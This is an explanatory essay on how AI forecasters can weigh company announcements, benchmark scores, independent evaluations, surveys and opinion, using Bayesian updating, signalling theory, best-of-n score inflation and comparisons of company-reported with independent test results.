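# How much weight to give different sources when forecasting AI: research papers, company claims, independent tests, surveys and opinion

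## Sources, claims and the weight a forecast gives them

AI forecasters try to estimate what artificial intelligence systems will be able to do by a given date, how widely people will use them, and what will change as a result. They draw on company announcements, laboratory tests, academic papers, surveys, official statistics and the opinions of people who follow the field. These sources differ in rigour, in speed and in how much their authors stand to gain from a particular answer, so forecasters have to decide how much weight to give each. Journals offer limited help with that decision. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), found that most forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most economically valuable work as well as people) appear on blogs,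 forums and prediction platforms.

### One question, four answers

One example is the question of how much AI will add to US productivity growth over the next ten years. Economists often measure productivity growth using total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output growth that extra labour and machinery do not explain. US TFP has mostly grown by less than 1% a year since the early 2000s, so even a few extra tenths of a percentage point would matter.

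Anthropic, which builds the Claude models, calculated that AI could add 1.8 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth, equivalent to about 1.1 points of total factor productivity (TFP) growth. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (*Economic Policy*), put the TFP gain far lower, at no more than 0.66% over a decade, or about 0.07 points a year. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed 69 economists, whose median forecast for 2030 was TFP growth of 1.2% a year, against 0.97% in 2025, a rise of about 0.2 points from all causes together. Carl Benedikt Frey of the Oxford Internet Institute, in a column for Social Europe, *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution* (2026), gives no figure for AI's contribution but expects it to disappoint, because people must spend much of the time they save checking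 what the AI produced.

The company's estimate is about sixteen times the professor's because they put different inputs into the same formula. Both use a version of Hulten's theorem, in which the gain to the whole economy is roughly the share of work that AI affects multiplied by the average saving on that work. Anthropic had Claude read 100,000 of its own conversations and estimate how long each task would have taken a professional without help, which gave a typical time saving of about 80%. The company then assumed that the whole US economy would adopt systems like Claude within ten years. Acemoglu used existing estimates of how much work AI affects and how much it saves, and argued that even those were probably too high because early experiments studied tasks that are easy to learn. Anthropic notes that randomised trials have typically found smaller savings than Claude's estimates, including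 56%, 26%, 14% and one below zero.

Averaging these estimates would make little sense, because they answer different questions. Anthropic calculated what would follow if everyone adopted today's models, and wrote that the result was not a prediction. Acemoglu estimated an upper limit from the evidence then available. The economists took everything into account in their forecasts, including trade wars and an ageing population.

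### The kinds of source

News of a new model usually comes first from the company that built it, which posts an announcement with selected test results on release day. For a frontier model (one of the most capable available at the time), the company usually adds a system card, a longer document on the model's capabilities, its risks and the company's safety tests. According to *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026), press releases and company blogs have replaced peer-reviewed papers as the main place where builders establish how good their models are.

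Most results in such documents are benchmark scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) adds to this definition that a community of researchers has typically chosen the test as a shared way to compare models. Companies often use benchmarks that don't meet this condition. Baack and colleagues collected 231 benchmarks from 139 model releases in 2025 and found that 63.2% of them were used by only one company.

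A score also depends on the harness, which is the software, prompts and tools the tester uses to run the model. A model that can execute code and try again after an error may do much better than the same model answering once from memory. Two honest testers can therefore publish different scores for the same model on the same benchmark.

Independent evaluations come from organisations that did not build the model. Sarma and colleagues name, among others, the research organisations METR, Epoch AI and Apollo Research, and two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Epoch AI also publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single score per model. This is useful because leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning that top models score too close to the maximum to tell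 apart. Epoch uses the models that took several tests to estimate how hard each test is and how able each model is, much as an examiner might compare pupils who sat different papers. The scale has no natural unit, but forecasters can use it to see how far apart models are and how fast the best score is rising.

Peer review is the check a paper goes through before a journal or conference accepts it. An editor sends the paper to other specialists, who look for errors, ask for changes and advise for or against publication. They judge the method and reasoning but seldom repeat the work. A preprint is a paper that its authors release before peer review, or without it. Economists call theirs working papers. The Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago issued *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* as a working paper, with a notice that the bank does not edit such papers and that any errors are the authors'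 own.

The same work often exists as both a draft and a journal article. Acemoglu's article circulated as a draft in April 2024, and its abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), gave the ceiling as 0.71%. The later abstract gave it as 0.66%. For this question, a forecaster who used the draft would have reached almost the same answer as one who waited for the journal version.

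Surveys ask users and firms what they do with AI, or ask experts what they expect from it. Opinion pieces give one author's interpretation, usually of data that someone else collected. News coverage repeats claims of every sort and tends to leave out their conditions. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Says AI Could Nearly Double US Productivity Growth* is a fair headline, but "could" is its only sign that the estimate assumes universal adoption within ten years and models that never improve.

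### Four kinds of claim

Forecasters need to sort claims as well as sources, because one document can contain claims that deserve very different weight. The easiest claim to check is a measured result, where somebody tested or counted something and others could in principle do it again. In its productivity study, for example, Anthropic tested whether Claude can judge how long work takes by comparing Claude's estimates for 1,000 software tasks with the hours that developers had logged. The rank correlation was 0.44, compared with 0.50 for the developers' own estimates. The tasks came from open-source projects, so another team could run a similar comparison.

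When an organisation reports on its private work, outsiders cannot see that work for themselves. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it described the model as "our first model that was instrumental in creating itself", a remark that Sarma and colleagues quote. The description may be accurate, but readers have only the company's word for how much the model contributed, and the company chose which part of its work to describe.

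Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a well-known prediction in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. Nobody can score it in full before the spring of 2030, when its five-year window ends.

Interpretations explain what a set of facts means, and people can disagree about them while accepting the same numbers. In February 2026 the economist Erik Brynjolfsson argued in the Financial Times that a productivity take-off had become visible in US data. *The AI-productivity pay off is here and it's slightly terrifying* (Carrigan, 2026) quotes his reasoning that officials had cut their count of new jobs by about 403,000 while output kept growing, which meant more output per worker. He put productivity growth for 2025 at roughly 2.7%. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the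 investment firm Apollo, saw no sign of AI in the same economy's employment, productivity or inflation, as Fortune (2026) reported.

Part of that dispute is about which measure to use. Firms can raise output per hour for a while by working their people and machines harder, and the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco publishes a total factor productivity series that removes this effect. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* reports that this series grew by 0.07% over the year to early 2026, while ordinary labour productivity grew by about 2.5%. The difference counts against reading the 2.5% figure as proof of an AI boom, but it does not rule out AI gains that are too small or too recent to show up.

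The kind of claim matters as much as the kind of source, because being reliable on one kind of claim does not make a source reliable on another. In July 2026 Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, argued that AI had caused no material rise in US unemployment. He was interpreting data already collected, while Amodei's warnings were predictions, so both could turn out right, even though Fortune (2026) saw a sharp tension between them. A forecaster who gives Anthropic a single grade has to give both claims the same weight. Similarly, peer reviewers could examine the model and inputs in Acemoglu's journal article but not the next ten years, so his ceiling remains a prediction.

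### Three things to forecast

Sarma and colleagues separate three events that people often confuse. A capability arrives when an AI system first has it, probably inside the company that built the system. It is deployed once widely used products or workflows include it. Its effects on society begin when it measurably changes productivity, jobs, national security or the balance between states. Computer scientists mostly forecast the arrival of capabilities, while economists mostly forecast effects, so a computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major impact on labour until 2045 could both be right.

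How far apart the three events fall is itself in dispute. American factories waited two to four decades after they first adopted electricity before productivity rose across the sector. ChatGPT, by contrast, reached 100 million users within two months, and software spreads without new wiring. Sarma and colleagues use the electrical precedent but warn against assuming that the old delays will hold. (Language models drafted most of their text, as the review discloses; the researchers directed the work and checked the claims and citations.)

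The survey by Karger and colleagues shows why it is useful to separate forecasts of AI capabilities from forecasts of their economic effects. They described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030 in terms of capabilities alone, asked how likely each was, and then asked what the economy would look like in each case. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the survey, reports in its summary, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, that economists gave moderate or rapid progress a combined probability of 61%, and specialists from AI companies and policy institutes gave it 62%. But when told to assume rapid progress, the median economist forecast annual GDP growth of 3.5% in the late 2040s, and the median AI specialist forecast 5.3%. The experts' disagreement about long-run outcomes came mainly from different views of how highly capable AI would affect the economy.

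A source can thus be the best available on one target and close to useless on another.

| Source | Does the capability exist? | Do people use it? | Has it changed society? |
|---|---|---|---|
| System card | Early and detailed, from an interested party | Very little | Predictions at most |
| Independent test | Good, for the tasks in the test | Nothing | Nothing |
| Company usage data | Indirect | Detailed, for one company's customers | Only with strong assumptions |
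| Survey of firms | Little | Broad, as firms describe themselves | Firms' own impressions |
| Official economic statistics | Nothing | Little | Direct but late, with AI's share hard to isolate |

Anthropic's productivity estimate starts in the middle column and ends in the right-hand one. The conversations are good evidence of what customers do with Claude. Each step from that usage to the US growth rate adds an assumption, so the evidence deserves less weight at each step.

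### Bias, noise and staleness

A source may also be wrong in three different ways. Bias is error that leans in the same direction each time, as when a company reports only its better results. Noise is scatter with no direction, such as the luck of which 69 economists answered a survey. Staleness affects a finding that was correct about the systems of its day and no longer describes current ones. A published figure x then has three parts:

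x = θ(then) + b + e

Here θ(then) is the true value when the researchers took their measurements, b is the bias and e the noise. The forecaster wants the value now, and can approximate it as

θ(now) ≈ (average of x) − b + g × a

where a is the age of the evidence and g the rate at which the quantity has been changing. In words: average out the noise, subtract the bias and correct for the age.

These remedies do not substitute for one another. Averaging n independent studies of equal quality divides the typical noise by the square root of n, so sixteen studies cut it to a quarter, but averaging does not reduce a bias that all the studies share. If ten companies each overstate how well their own product performs, the average of their claims will be precise but still too high. Averaging twenty careful trials of models from 2023 also gives a precise estimate, but only of how models performed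 in 2023.

Karger and colleagues handled bias and noise in separate steps. The economists who took part were younger and more often European than the invited group as a whole, so the researchers corrected for this bias by giving more weight to groups that had responded less often. They then took the median forecast, which limits the effect of a few extreme answers. Neither step accounts for the age of the answers, which came in between October 2025 and February 2026. Sarma and colleagues count four leading companies that released major new models within a single 25-day stretch of that period.

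Subtracting a bias is hard because it requires an estimate of the bias's size. That estimate has to come from cases where the truth later became known, and Sarma and colleagues describe AGI forecasting as a field that lacks resolved forecasts, meaning those whose outcome is known. If nobody has measured the bias, a forecaster can widen the range of plausible values but has little basis for moving its centre by any particular amount.

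A single figure can have faults that bias it in opposite directions. Anthropic's estimate of 1.8 points left out the time people spend checking and repairing Claude's work after the conversation ends, which makes it too high. The Decoder reports that the company later halved the estimate after accounting for how often Claude fails at its tasks. But Anthropic had also assumed in the original calculation that for ten years AI would be no better than the models then on sale, so it thought the figure might be closer to a lower bound. Discounting the figure because a company published it corrects for the overstatement but not for the assumption that AI won't improve.

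## How a source's interests, selection and age change what its claim is worth

Forecasters cannot apply one standard discount to every company claim, because the right discount depends on what the company would have published if the claim were false. They can work it out with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. In its odds form the rule is

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

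Odds are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 20% means odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. A ratio of 1 means the evidence is equally likely either way, so it should not change the forecast, even if it looks impressive.

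### A worked example

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that a company's new model can do a month of software work unaided. She thinks the company would be 90% likely to announce this if it were true and 60% likely if it were false, since an enthusiastic team can mistake a few good demonstrations for proof of this ability. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, so the announcement raises the odds from 0.25 to 0.375, a probability of 27%.

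An independent laboratory then tests the model. A model with the capability would pass with probability 0.8 and a model without it with probability 0.05, so a pass has a likelihood ratio of 16. If the model passes, the odds that it has the capability rise to 6 to 1, a probability of 86%. Most of the strength of this evidence comes from the low rate of false passes. If one in five models without the capability could pass, the ratio would be 4 and the probability would be only 60%. If the false-pass rate stayed at 5% but the test never failed a capable model, the probability would rise only from 86% to 88%.

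Multiplying the two ratios is valid only if the announcement and the test would be wrong for separate reasons. If the company trained its model on tasks similar to those in the laboratory's test, an incapable model that impressed its builders would also be more likely to pass, so the ratio for the pass should be below 16.

In the same example, the company's silence is also evidence. The company would say nothing with probability 0.1 if it had the capability and 0.4 if it did not, a ratio of 0.25, so silence should lower the forecast from 20% to about 6%. Forecasters easily miss this because silence isn't reported as news. Over many such cases, the company would make an announcement 66% of the time and stay silent 34% of the time. A forecaster who moved to 27% after each announcement but stayed at 20% after each silence would give an average forecast of about 25%, although the company has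 the capability in only 20% of cases.

These probabilities are judgements about how a company behaves, and economists have studied what makes an interested party's words informative.

### Cheap talk

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modelled a well-informed sender who advises a receiver, whose decision then affects them both. The sender's words cost nothing and nobody can check them, which is why economists call this cheap talk. In equilibrium the sender in effect reveals only a range within which the true value lies. (Kono and Kandori (2021) found and corrected errors in the proof, but the theorem stands.)

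Suppose a company knows its model's ability on a scale from 0 to 100, and readers think every value is equally likely. Readers want to estimate the ability correctly, but the company wants their estimate to be 10 points too high. The company could not keep reporting exact figures honestly, because if readers believed them, it would gain by adding 10 points. Readers would learn to subtract those points, and the company would then have to add more.

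The company can still be believed if its message is coarse. If it says only whether its model is above or below 30, readers estimate 65 or 15, the midpoints of the two ranges. A company whose model is at exactly 30 would like readers to believe 40, which is 25 points from either estimate, so it has no preference between the two messages. Companies with better models prefer to say "above" and those with worse models prefer "below", so both messages are true. If the company wanted readers to overestimate by only 5 points, it could credibly use three categories. If it wanted 25 points or more, readers could learn nothing from what it said.

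*Cheap Talk*, a set of MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides, covers the two extremes: a sender can reveal everything it knows when it and the receiver want the same thing, and its talk is worthless when their interests are exactly opposed. When a company gives a precise figure that forecasters can't check, such as the share of its research it attributes to its own model, they can therefore treat the figure as a broad category like "a lot" or "a little".

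In the model, readers know which way the sender wants to push them, and by how much. But an AI company may want investors to think its system is highly capable and regulators to think it is harmless, and both groups read the same document. Readers cannot always tell which audience a sentence was for, so they may be unsure even which way it exaggerates.

Lying also has consequences that the model leaves out. Customers can try a released AI model themselves, and investors can sue over false statements. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a continuum from cheap talk to claims that the sender can withhold but not falsify. Remarks about unreleased AI models are close to cheap talk, while scores that anyone can reproduce are near the other end.

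### Disclosure and silence

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) analyses sellers who may be vague but may not lie. In one example, a monopolist sells boxes that can each hold up to 100 apples. If the label reads "at least six", a rational buyer concludes that the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have printed "at least seven" and charged more. If there is no label, the buyer concludes that the box is empty. Sellers who expect this reasoning disclose everything, even when the news is bad.

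Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman with several pieces of data about a product. Buyers suspect he is hiding something unfavourable, so his best response is to hide nothing. In a second version, buyers can absorb only a few facts, so the salesman shows the most favourable ones. Buyers then assume each fact he left out is no better than the worst one he showed.

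A release-day table of test results resembles this second version. If a company shows ten scores where its model beats its rivals, readers should suspect that the model does less well on the tests it left out. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026), a position paper that argues for fuller documentation, concedes that developers have an incentive to disclose selectively. It predicts that this will become harder when documentation has to agree with usage policies and licences, and when third parties audit the claims.

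Grossman's result holds only if disclosure costs nothing, buyers can check what is disclosed, and buyers know that the seller knows the answer. Milgrom adds that buyers must in effect be able to verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." Outsiders rarely have a list of the tests that an AI company ran. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which proposes a standard format for reporting AI tests, therefore asks testers to explain how they deal with the risk of unreported evaluations and what legal or strategic constraints limited publication.

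A company may also have nothing clear to report. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes a seller whose tests are sometimes inconclusive. He announces high quality when he finds it and stays silent when he finds low quality or gets no clear result. Buyers cannot tell which of the two explains his silence, so it is weaker evidence of low quality than in Grossman's market.

Companies can have other reasons to keep quiet. Publishing a result may help competitors or show potential attackers what a model can do. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the company in the worked example has such a reason and would stay silent whether or not the capability exists. The probability of silence is then 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.37 if the capability exists and 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.58 if it does not. The ratio of these probabilities is about 0.64, so the forecast falls from 20% to 14% instead of to 6%.

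Silence can also be evidence that a model has a capability, because a company may want to hide a dangerous one. If the company would stay silent with probability 0.5 when its model has the capability and 0.4 when it doesn't, silence raises a 20% forecast that the model has it to about 24%. Forecasters should therefore treat silence as evidence of a poor result mainly when a company would normally want to publicize a good one and publishing it would reveal little, as with a score on a popular public benchmark. Silence about a model's ability to attack computer networks is much harder to interpret.

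### Costly signals

When a speaker's words are weak evidence, people can look at what the speaker gave up to send the message. Spence (1973) showed in *Job Market Signaling* when this works. In his example, less able workers produce 1 unit for an employer and able workers produce 2, but the employer cannot tell them apart before hiring. Education does not raise their output. An amount y of education costs less able workers y and able workers y/2, because able workers find studying easier.

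The employer offers a wage of 2 to anyone with at least y* of education and a wage of 1 to everyone else. Getting y* of education costs less able workers y* and able workers y*/2. Less able workers therefore don't get it if 2 − y* is less than 1, and able workers do if 2 − y*/2 is more than 1. Both conditions hold when y* is between 1 and 2, so the employer can identify the able workers by their education. If education cost both groups the same, no value of y* would separate them. Even an expensive signal is informative only if it costs less for people who have the quality than for people who lack it.

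A launch event fails that test, since it costs about the same whether the model is good or bad. Giving outside testers free access and letting them publish whatever they find is a better signal, because it does a company little harm if its claims are true and a lot if they are false. Heavy spending on data centres suggests that managers expect demand or progress, because the investment would otherwise lose money, but they may be wrong. A rich company can also afford a failed bet more easily than a poor one, so the same sum is weaker evidence of confidence when a rich company spends it.

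Spence assumed that job seekers enter the market too rarely to build a reputation, so employers have to rely on signals that are hard to acquire. AI companies release models repeatedly, so a company that expects people to check its claims has a reason to keep even its easily made statements accurate. But concern for reputation encourages accuracy only in claims that somebody eventually checks, which can include a benchmark score but seldom an account of private research.

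### The best of several results

Companies can overstate performance without publishing a false number by reporting only a model's best run, because its score varies each time a test is run. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran 12 combinations of model, harness and settings ten times each on SWE-Bench-Verified, a benchmark of 500 software problems. The best and worst runs of the same combination differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. The standard deviation, or typical distance from the average, ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points. Turning off the deliberate randomness in the models' answers did not remove the variation.

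Scores on other benchmarks vary by a similar or larger amount between runs. *AgentLens* (2026) reports a standard deviation of 0.94 points over five runs of one mid-range model. *Accelerate Bench* (2026) repeated its tests three times with eight newer systems and found standard deviations between 0.6 and 3.9 points. A standard deviation of 2 points is therefore realistic, although it is higher than any of the SWE-Bench-Verified figures.

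Suppose a company runs a model five times and publishes the best score. If the runs vary independently and their scores follow a bell curve, the best of five will be, on average, 1.16 standard deviations above the true mean. With a standard deviation of 2 points, the published score would overstate the model's average performance by about 2.3 points.

| Runs to choose from | Overstatement if the standard deviation is 1 point | If it is 2 points | If it is 4 points |
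|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 2.3 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 3.1 | 6.2 |
| 50 | 2.2 | 4.5 | 9.0 |

The overstatement rises quickly over the first few runs and slowly after that, so the amount of scatter matters more than the exact number of attempts. The overstatement also matters far more when two models are close than when the gap is large. If two models are equally good, and one company publishes the best of five runs while the other publishes its only run, the first company will report the higher score five times in six. In *Accelerate Bench*, by contrast, the same systems came first, second and last in all three rounds. A company that publishes the average of its five runs removes the bias and cuts the noise from 2 points to about 0.9.

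Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, provides evidence that companies choose among results. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that some companies could test several versions privately and publish only the best one. They counted 27 private versions from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release. To measure the effect of luck, they entered two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were about 20 points each way, so they overlapped.

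The size of the effect is disputed. The simulation by Singh and colleagues gives inconsistent figures, with a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. LMArena, which runs the site, objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the simulation used an arbitrary amount of variation. It estimates the gain at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and expects that gain to vanish as new votes come in. Neither side is neutral, since LMArena is defending its own site and several of the critics worked for Cohere, whose models compete on it.

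The best-of-n calculation explains much of the disagreement. A gain of 11 points from 50 tries implies a standard deviation of about 5 points. The two identical copies had wider margins. If those are the usual 95% ranges, they imply a standard deviation of about 10 points, and the best of 27 equal versions would then gain about 20 points. Both estimates can be right for different numbers of votes. LMArena also has a point about fresh data, because continued voting measures the chosen model again and dilutes the early luck. A score in a system card isn't corrected this way unless somebody repeats the test.

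Choosing the best of several different models is legitimate if the company then releases that model, since part of its lead is real, but luck still inflates its score. Luck also inflates the top score in any ranking, even when nobody selects results on purpose. Milgrom describes a similar effect in auctions, called the winner's curse, in which the winning bidder has usually overestimated what the prize is worth. The model that leads a noisy leaderboard has probably had some luck too, so forecasters can expect its score to fall a little on a retest.

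### Ten articles, one source

If ten news sites report the company's announcement from the worked example, the forecast should stay at 27%, where the announcement alone put it. The sites will repeat the announcement whether or not it is true, so each article has a likelihood ratio of 1. A careless forecaster who multiplied the odds by 1.5 for each article would go from 20% to 94%. An article adds evidence only if its reporter did something that could have exposed a false claim, such as running the model or interviewing someone who had.

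Sources can depend on one another in less obvious ways. Bovens and Hartmann (2002), in *Bayesian networks and the problem of unreliable instruments*, compared ways of testing a hypothesis with instruments that might not work, among them repeating the same measurement and calibrating the instrument. A simplified model shows what is at stake. Suppose that a source is reliable with probability r, in which case it always reports the truth. If it is unreliable, it gives a positive report with probability a, whatever the truth. The likelihood ratio for n positive reports from this one source is

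1 + r / ((1 − r) × aⁿ)

With r and a both at 0.5, one positive report has a ratio of 3. Two reports from separate sources have a ratio of 3 × 3 = 9, while two from the same source have a ratio of only 5, because both are uninformative if that source is unreliable. A forecaster who started at 20% would reach 69% with separate sources and 56% with a single source.

Two reports from one source can be stronger evidence than one report from each of two independent sources. Hartmann and Bovens (2001), in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis and the Reliability of Instruments*, examined the common view that several independent instruments confirm a hypothesis better than one does. In the simplified model, suppose a source has a 0.2 chance of being reliable (r) and an unreliable source has a 0.2 chance of giving a positive report (a). Two positive reports then have a likelihood ratio of 7.3 if they come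 from one source, against 5.1 if they come from two. An unreliable source would rarely give two positive reports in a row, so getting two suggests that the source is reliable.

That exception depends on Bovens and Hartmann's treatment of unreliable sources as random, which Claveau (2013) criticised in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*. An unreliable company is more likely to be consistently enthusiastic. If it always reports success, a equals 1 and the ratio is 2, whether there is one report or a hundred. Further good news from the company then adds nothing after the first report, whereas one bad result would be very informative.

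Numerical estimates are also worth less when their errors are correlated. If the errors in n equally good estimates have an average correlation of ρ, together the estimates are worth n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. Ten forecasts whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 are worth about 1.8 independent forecasts. Analysts who read the same blogs and use the same benchmark charts may well have errors this correlated, so a consensus among them deserves much less weight than one among the same number of independent analysts.

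### Old evidence and new

An old measurement has its original error plus whatever the forecaster does not know about the change since then. When the two are independent, their squares add:

total error² = m² + (u × a)²

Here m is the measurement error, a is now the age of the evidence in years, and u is the uncertainty about how much the quantity changes in a year. The forecaster first adds the expected change, so only the uncertainty around it counts as error. For studies of AI, the age should run from the release of the newest model that the researchers tested, which means that a paper published last week may already be old. (If progress comes in unpredictable jumps instead of at a steady but unknown rate, the second term grows in proportion to a rather than to its square.)

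Suppose a careful trial found a success rate of 40% on a set of office tasks, with an error of 2 points, using a model that is now 18 months old. A forecaster thinks success rates on these tasks have been rising by 20 points a year, give or take 8, which is 30 points over 18 months, give or take 12. Her estimate for today's models is therefore 70%, with an error of about 12 points (the square root of 2² + 12²).

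A company now reports 80% for its new model on the same tasks, also with a measurement error of 2 points. The forecaster believes, from past comparisons of company and independent scores, that such reports run 5 points too high, give or take 4. She subtracts 5 and gets 75%, with an error of √(2² + 4²), or about 4.5 points. The company's figure is a better guide than the unbiased trial, despite its bias. It would still be better than the trial if she took the 80% at face value, with a typical error of 6.7 points.

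If both sources have equal measurement errors, the new one is the better guide once u × a exceeds the uncertainty about its bias. Here that takes 4/8 of a year, or six months. If u were only 1 point a year instead of 8, the trial would remain the better guide for four years. If nobody had compared company scores with independent ones, and the uncertainty about the bias were therefore 15 points instead of 4, the trial would still be slightly better at 18 months.

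The forecaster can combine the two estimates. If their errors are independent, she should weight each estimate by one divided by its squared error, which gives the company's corrected figure 88% of the weight and the trial 12%. The combined estimate is about 74%, with an error of 4.2 points, only a little smaller than the error of the company's corrected figure alone.

The old trial may be more useful for measuring the company's bias. If the company had reported 46% for the model that scored 40% in the trial, the forecaster could estimate the overstatement at 6 points and subtract that from the new figure. A single comparison gives only a rough estimate, and the company may have changed its methods since, but several comparisons would reduce the uncertainty about the bias, and the forecaster could then give the company's next announcement more weight.

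## Companies' reported test results compared with independent tests

Forecasters can estimate the bias in company scores by comparing them with other people's results for the same models on the same tests. Epoch AI did this with GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics that require graduate-level knowledge. For each of eight companies, Epoch took the best model it had tested and looked up the company's published score.

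| Model | Company's score (%) | Epoch's score (%) | Epoch's standard error | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 85.7 | 84.5 | 2.2 | +1.2 |
| Opus 4.1 (Anthropic) | 74.9 | 73.2 | 3.2 | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | 3.2 | −0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 69.8 | 67.0 | 2.8 | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 87.5 | 87.0 | 2.0 | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 86.4 | 84.8 | 2.6 | +1.6 |
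| Qwen 3 (Alibaba) | 71.1 | 70.7 | 2.7 | +0.4 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 (third party) | 51.3 | 2.7 | −2.7 |

Mistral had published no GPQA score, so Epoch used a third party's figure that the company had endorsed.

Epoch treated its own score as the true one and tested whether each company's score differed from it by more than chance would explain. It divided each difference by the standard error, the typical chance error in its own score. For GPT-5 this gives 1.2/2.2, or 0.55. By the usual 5% standard, a difference counts as real only if the result is above 1.96 or below −1.96, and the largest results were 1.0 for Llama 4 Maverick and −1.0 for Mistral Large. Epoch concluded that systematic overestimation is rare. It also found no sign that companies had raised their scores by having a model answer each question many times and taking the most common answer.

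This test could only have caught large exaggerations, because with standard errors of 2 to 3.2 points, a company would have had to overstate its score by about 4 to 6 points to fail. Epoch also compared scores one model at a time, so it could have missed a small bias shared across companies, which would show up only in the average. Six of the seven company-reported scores are higher than Epoch's, and the average difference across all seven is 1.1 points. If each score were equally likely to be higher or lower than Epoch's, at least six of the seven would be higher about one time in 16.

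The seven differences have a standard deviation of only 1.0 point, much less than expected from Epoch's standard errors. This is probably because the companies and Epoch used the same 198 questions, so an unusually easy or hard set would have raised or lowered both scores. Based on that standard deviation, the average overstatement is probably between 0.2 and 2.1 points (a 95% range). Including Mistral's figure changes the range to −0.7 to 2.0. The apparent bias therefore depends on excluding one model, but either way a typical overstatement of much more than 2 points on this benchmark is unlikely.

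This result may not hold for other benchmarks, as Epoch acknowledges. GPQA Diamond is one of the few that many companies use, and it is cheap and simple to run, so a company that inflated its score could expect someone to notice. The sample also includes only one model per company, usually a flagship that many outsiders would test.

### A larger sample with a larger gap

*Close, But How Close?* (2026), from SPAR, a fellowship programme for AI safety research, compared self-reported and independent scores for the same model on the same test, using 194 pairs of scores from 15 benchmarks. The companies' scores were 5.0 points higher on average, with a 95% range of 3.5 to 6.6. The gap did not differ significantly between American and Chinese companies.

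SPAR's *How We Built This*, the study's account of its methods, gives reasons for caution. A language model decided which names in three databases referred to the same model or benchmark, and helped judge whether the two testers had used the same set-up. An audit of the method identified 27 problems. The most serious included a selection of model versions that favoured reasoning models, rough rules for putting scores on a common scale, and arbitrary cut-offs for outliers. The sample also includes only models with both a company-reported and an independent score, and the method cannot detect whether a company trained its model on the test questions.

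Some of the published figures are inconsistent. The methods page presents a pair with a gap of 0.2 points as typical of the average, but the reported average is 5.0. Donahue (2026), in *About This Project*, gives a p-value of 0.13 for the difference between American and Chinese companies, while the main page gives 0.29. The two pages also give different numbers of benchmarks, 350 and 291. Both give the five-point average and the 194 pairs, but forecasters should treat five points as a rough estimate until somebody repeats the work.

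The gap also appears to vary a lot between pairs. If the study treated its 194 pairs as independent, the width of its range implies that individual gaps have a standard deviation of about 11 points. A forecaster who subtracts 5 points from a new company score could then easily be wrong by 10 points in either direction. In the earlier office-task example, the forecaster put the uncertainty about the company's bias at 4 points. If it were 11 points, the company's new figure would be hardly more accurate than the 18-month-old trial.

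### Differences that come from the settings

A five-point gap between a company's score and an independent one may come partly from different test settings rather than exaggeration. Epoch AI ran one open model on GPQA Diamond with various prompts and degrees of randomness, and the model's average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. The test has only 198 questions, so chance alone could explain that spread.

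The harness matters much more on agentic benchmarks, where a model uses tools over many steps. On SWE-bench Verified, Epoch found that changing the harness moved GPT-5's score by up to 11% and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%. MiniMax reported a 23-point difference on another agentic test between two ways of connecting to its own model. Independent scores can also be too low because some services that testers use to access a model cut its answers short or return errors.

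Companies know their own models' best settings and have an incentive to use them. An outside tester who wants a fair comparison may run every model the same way. The company's score then shows what its model can do when set up well, while the independent score shows how it compares with other models. Putting the two kinds of score side by side can mislead readers. When OpenAI released GPT-4o in 2024, it reported 88.7% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with the model reasoning step by step before it answered, which the rival models in the comparison had not done. According to Asterisk's *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?*, GPT-4o scored 87.2% by the rivals' method. OpenAI disclosed the difference in a caption.

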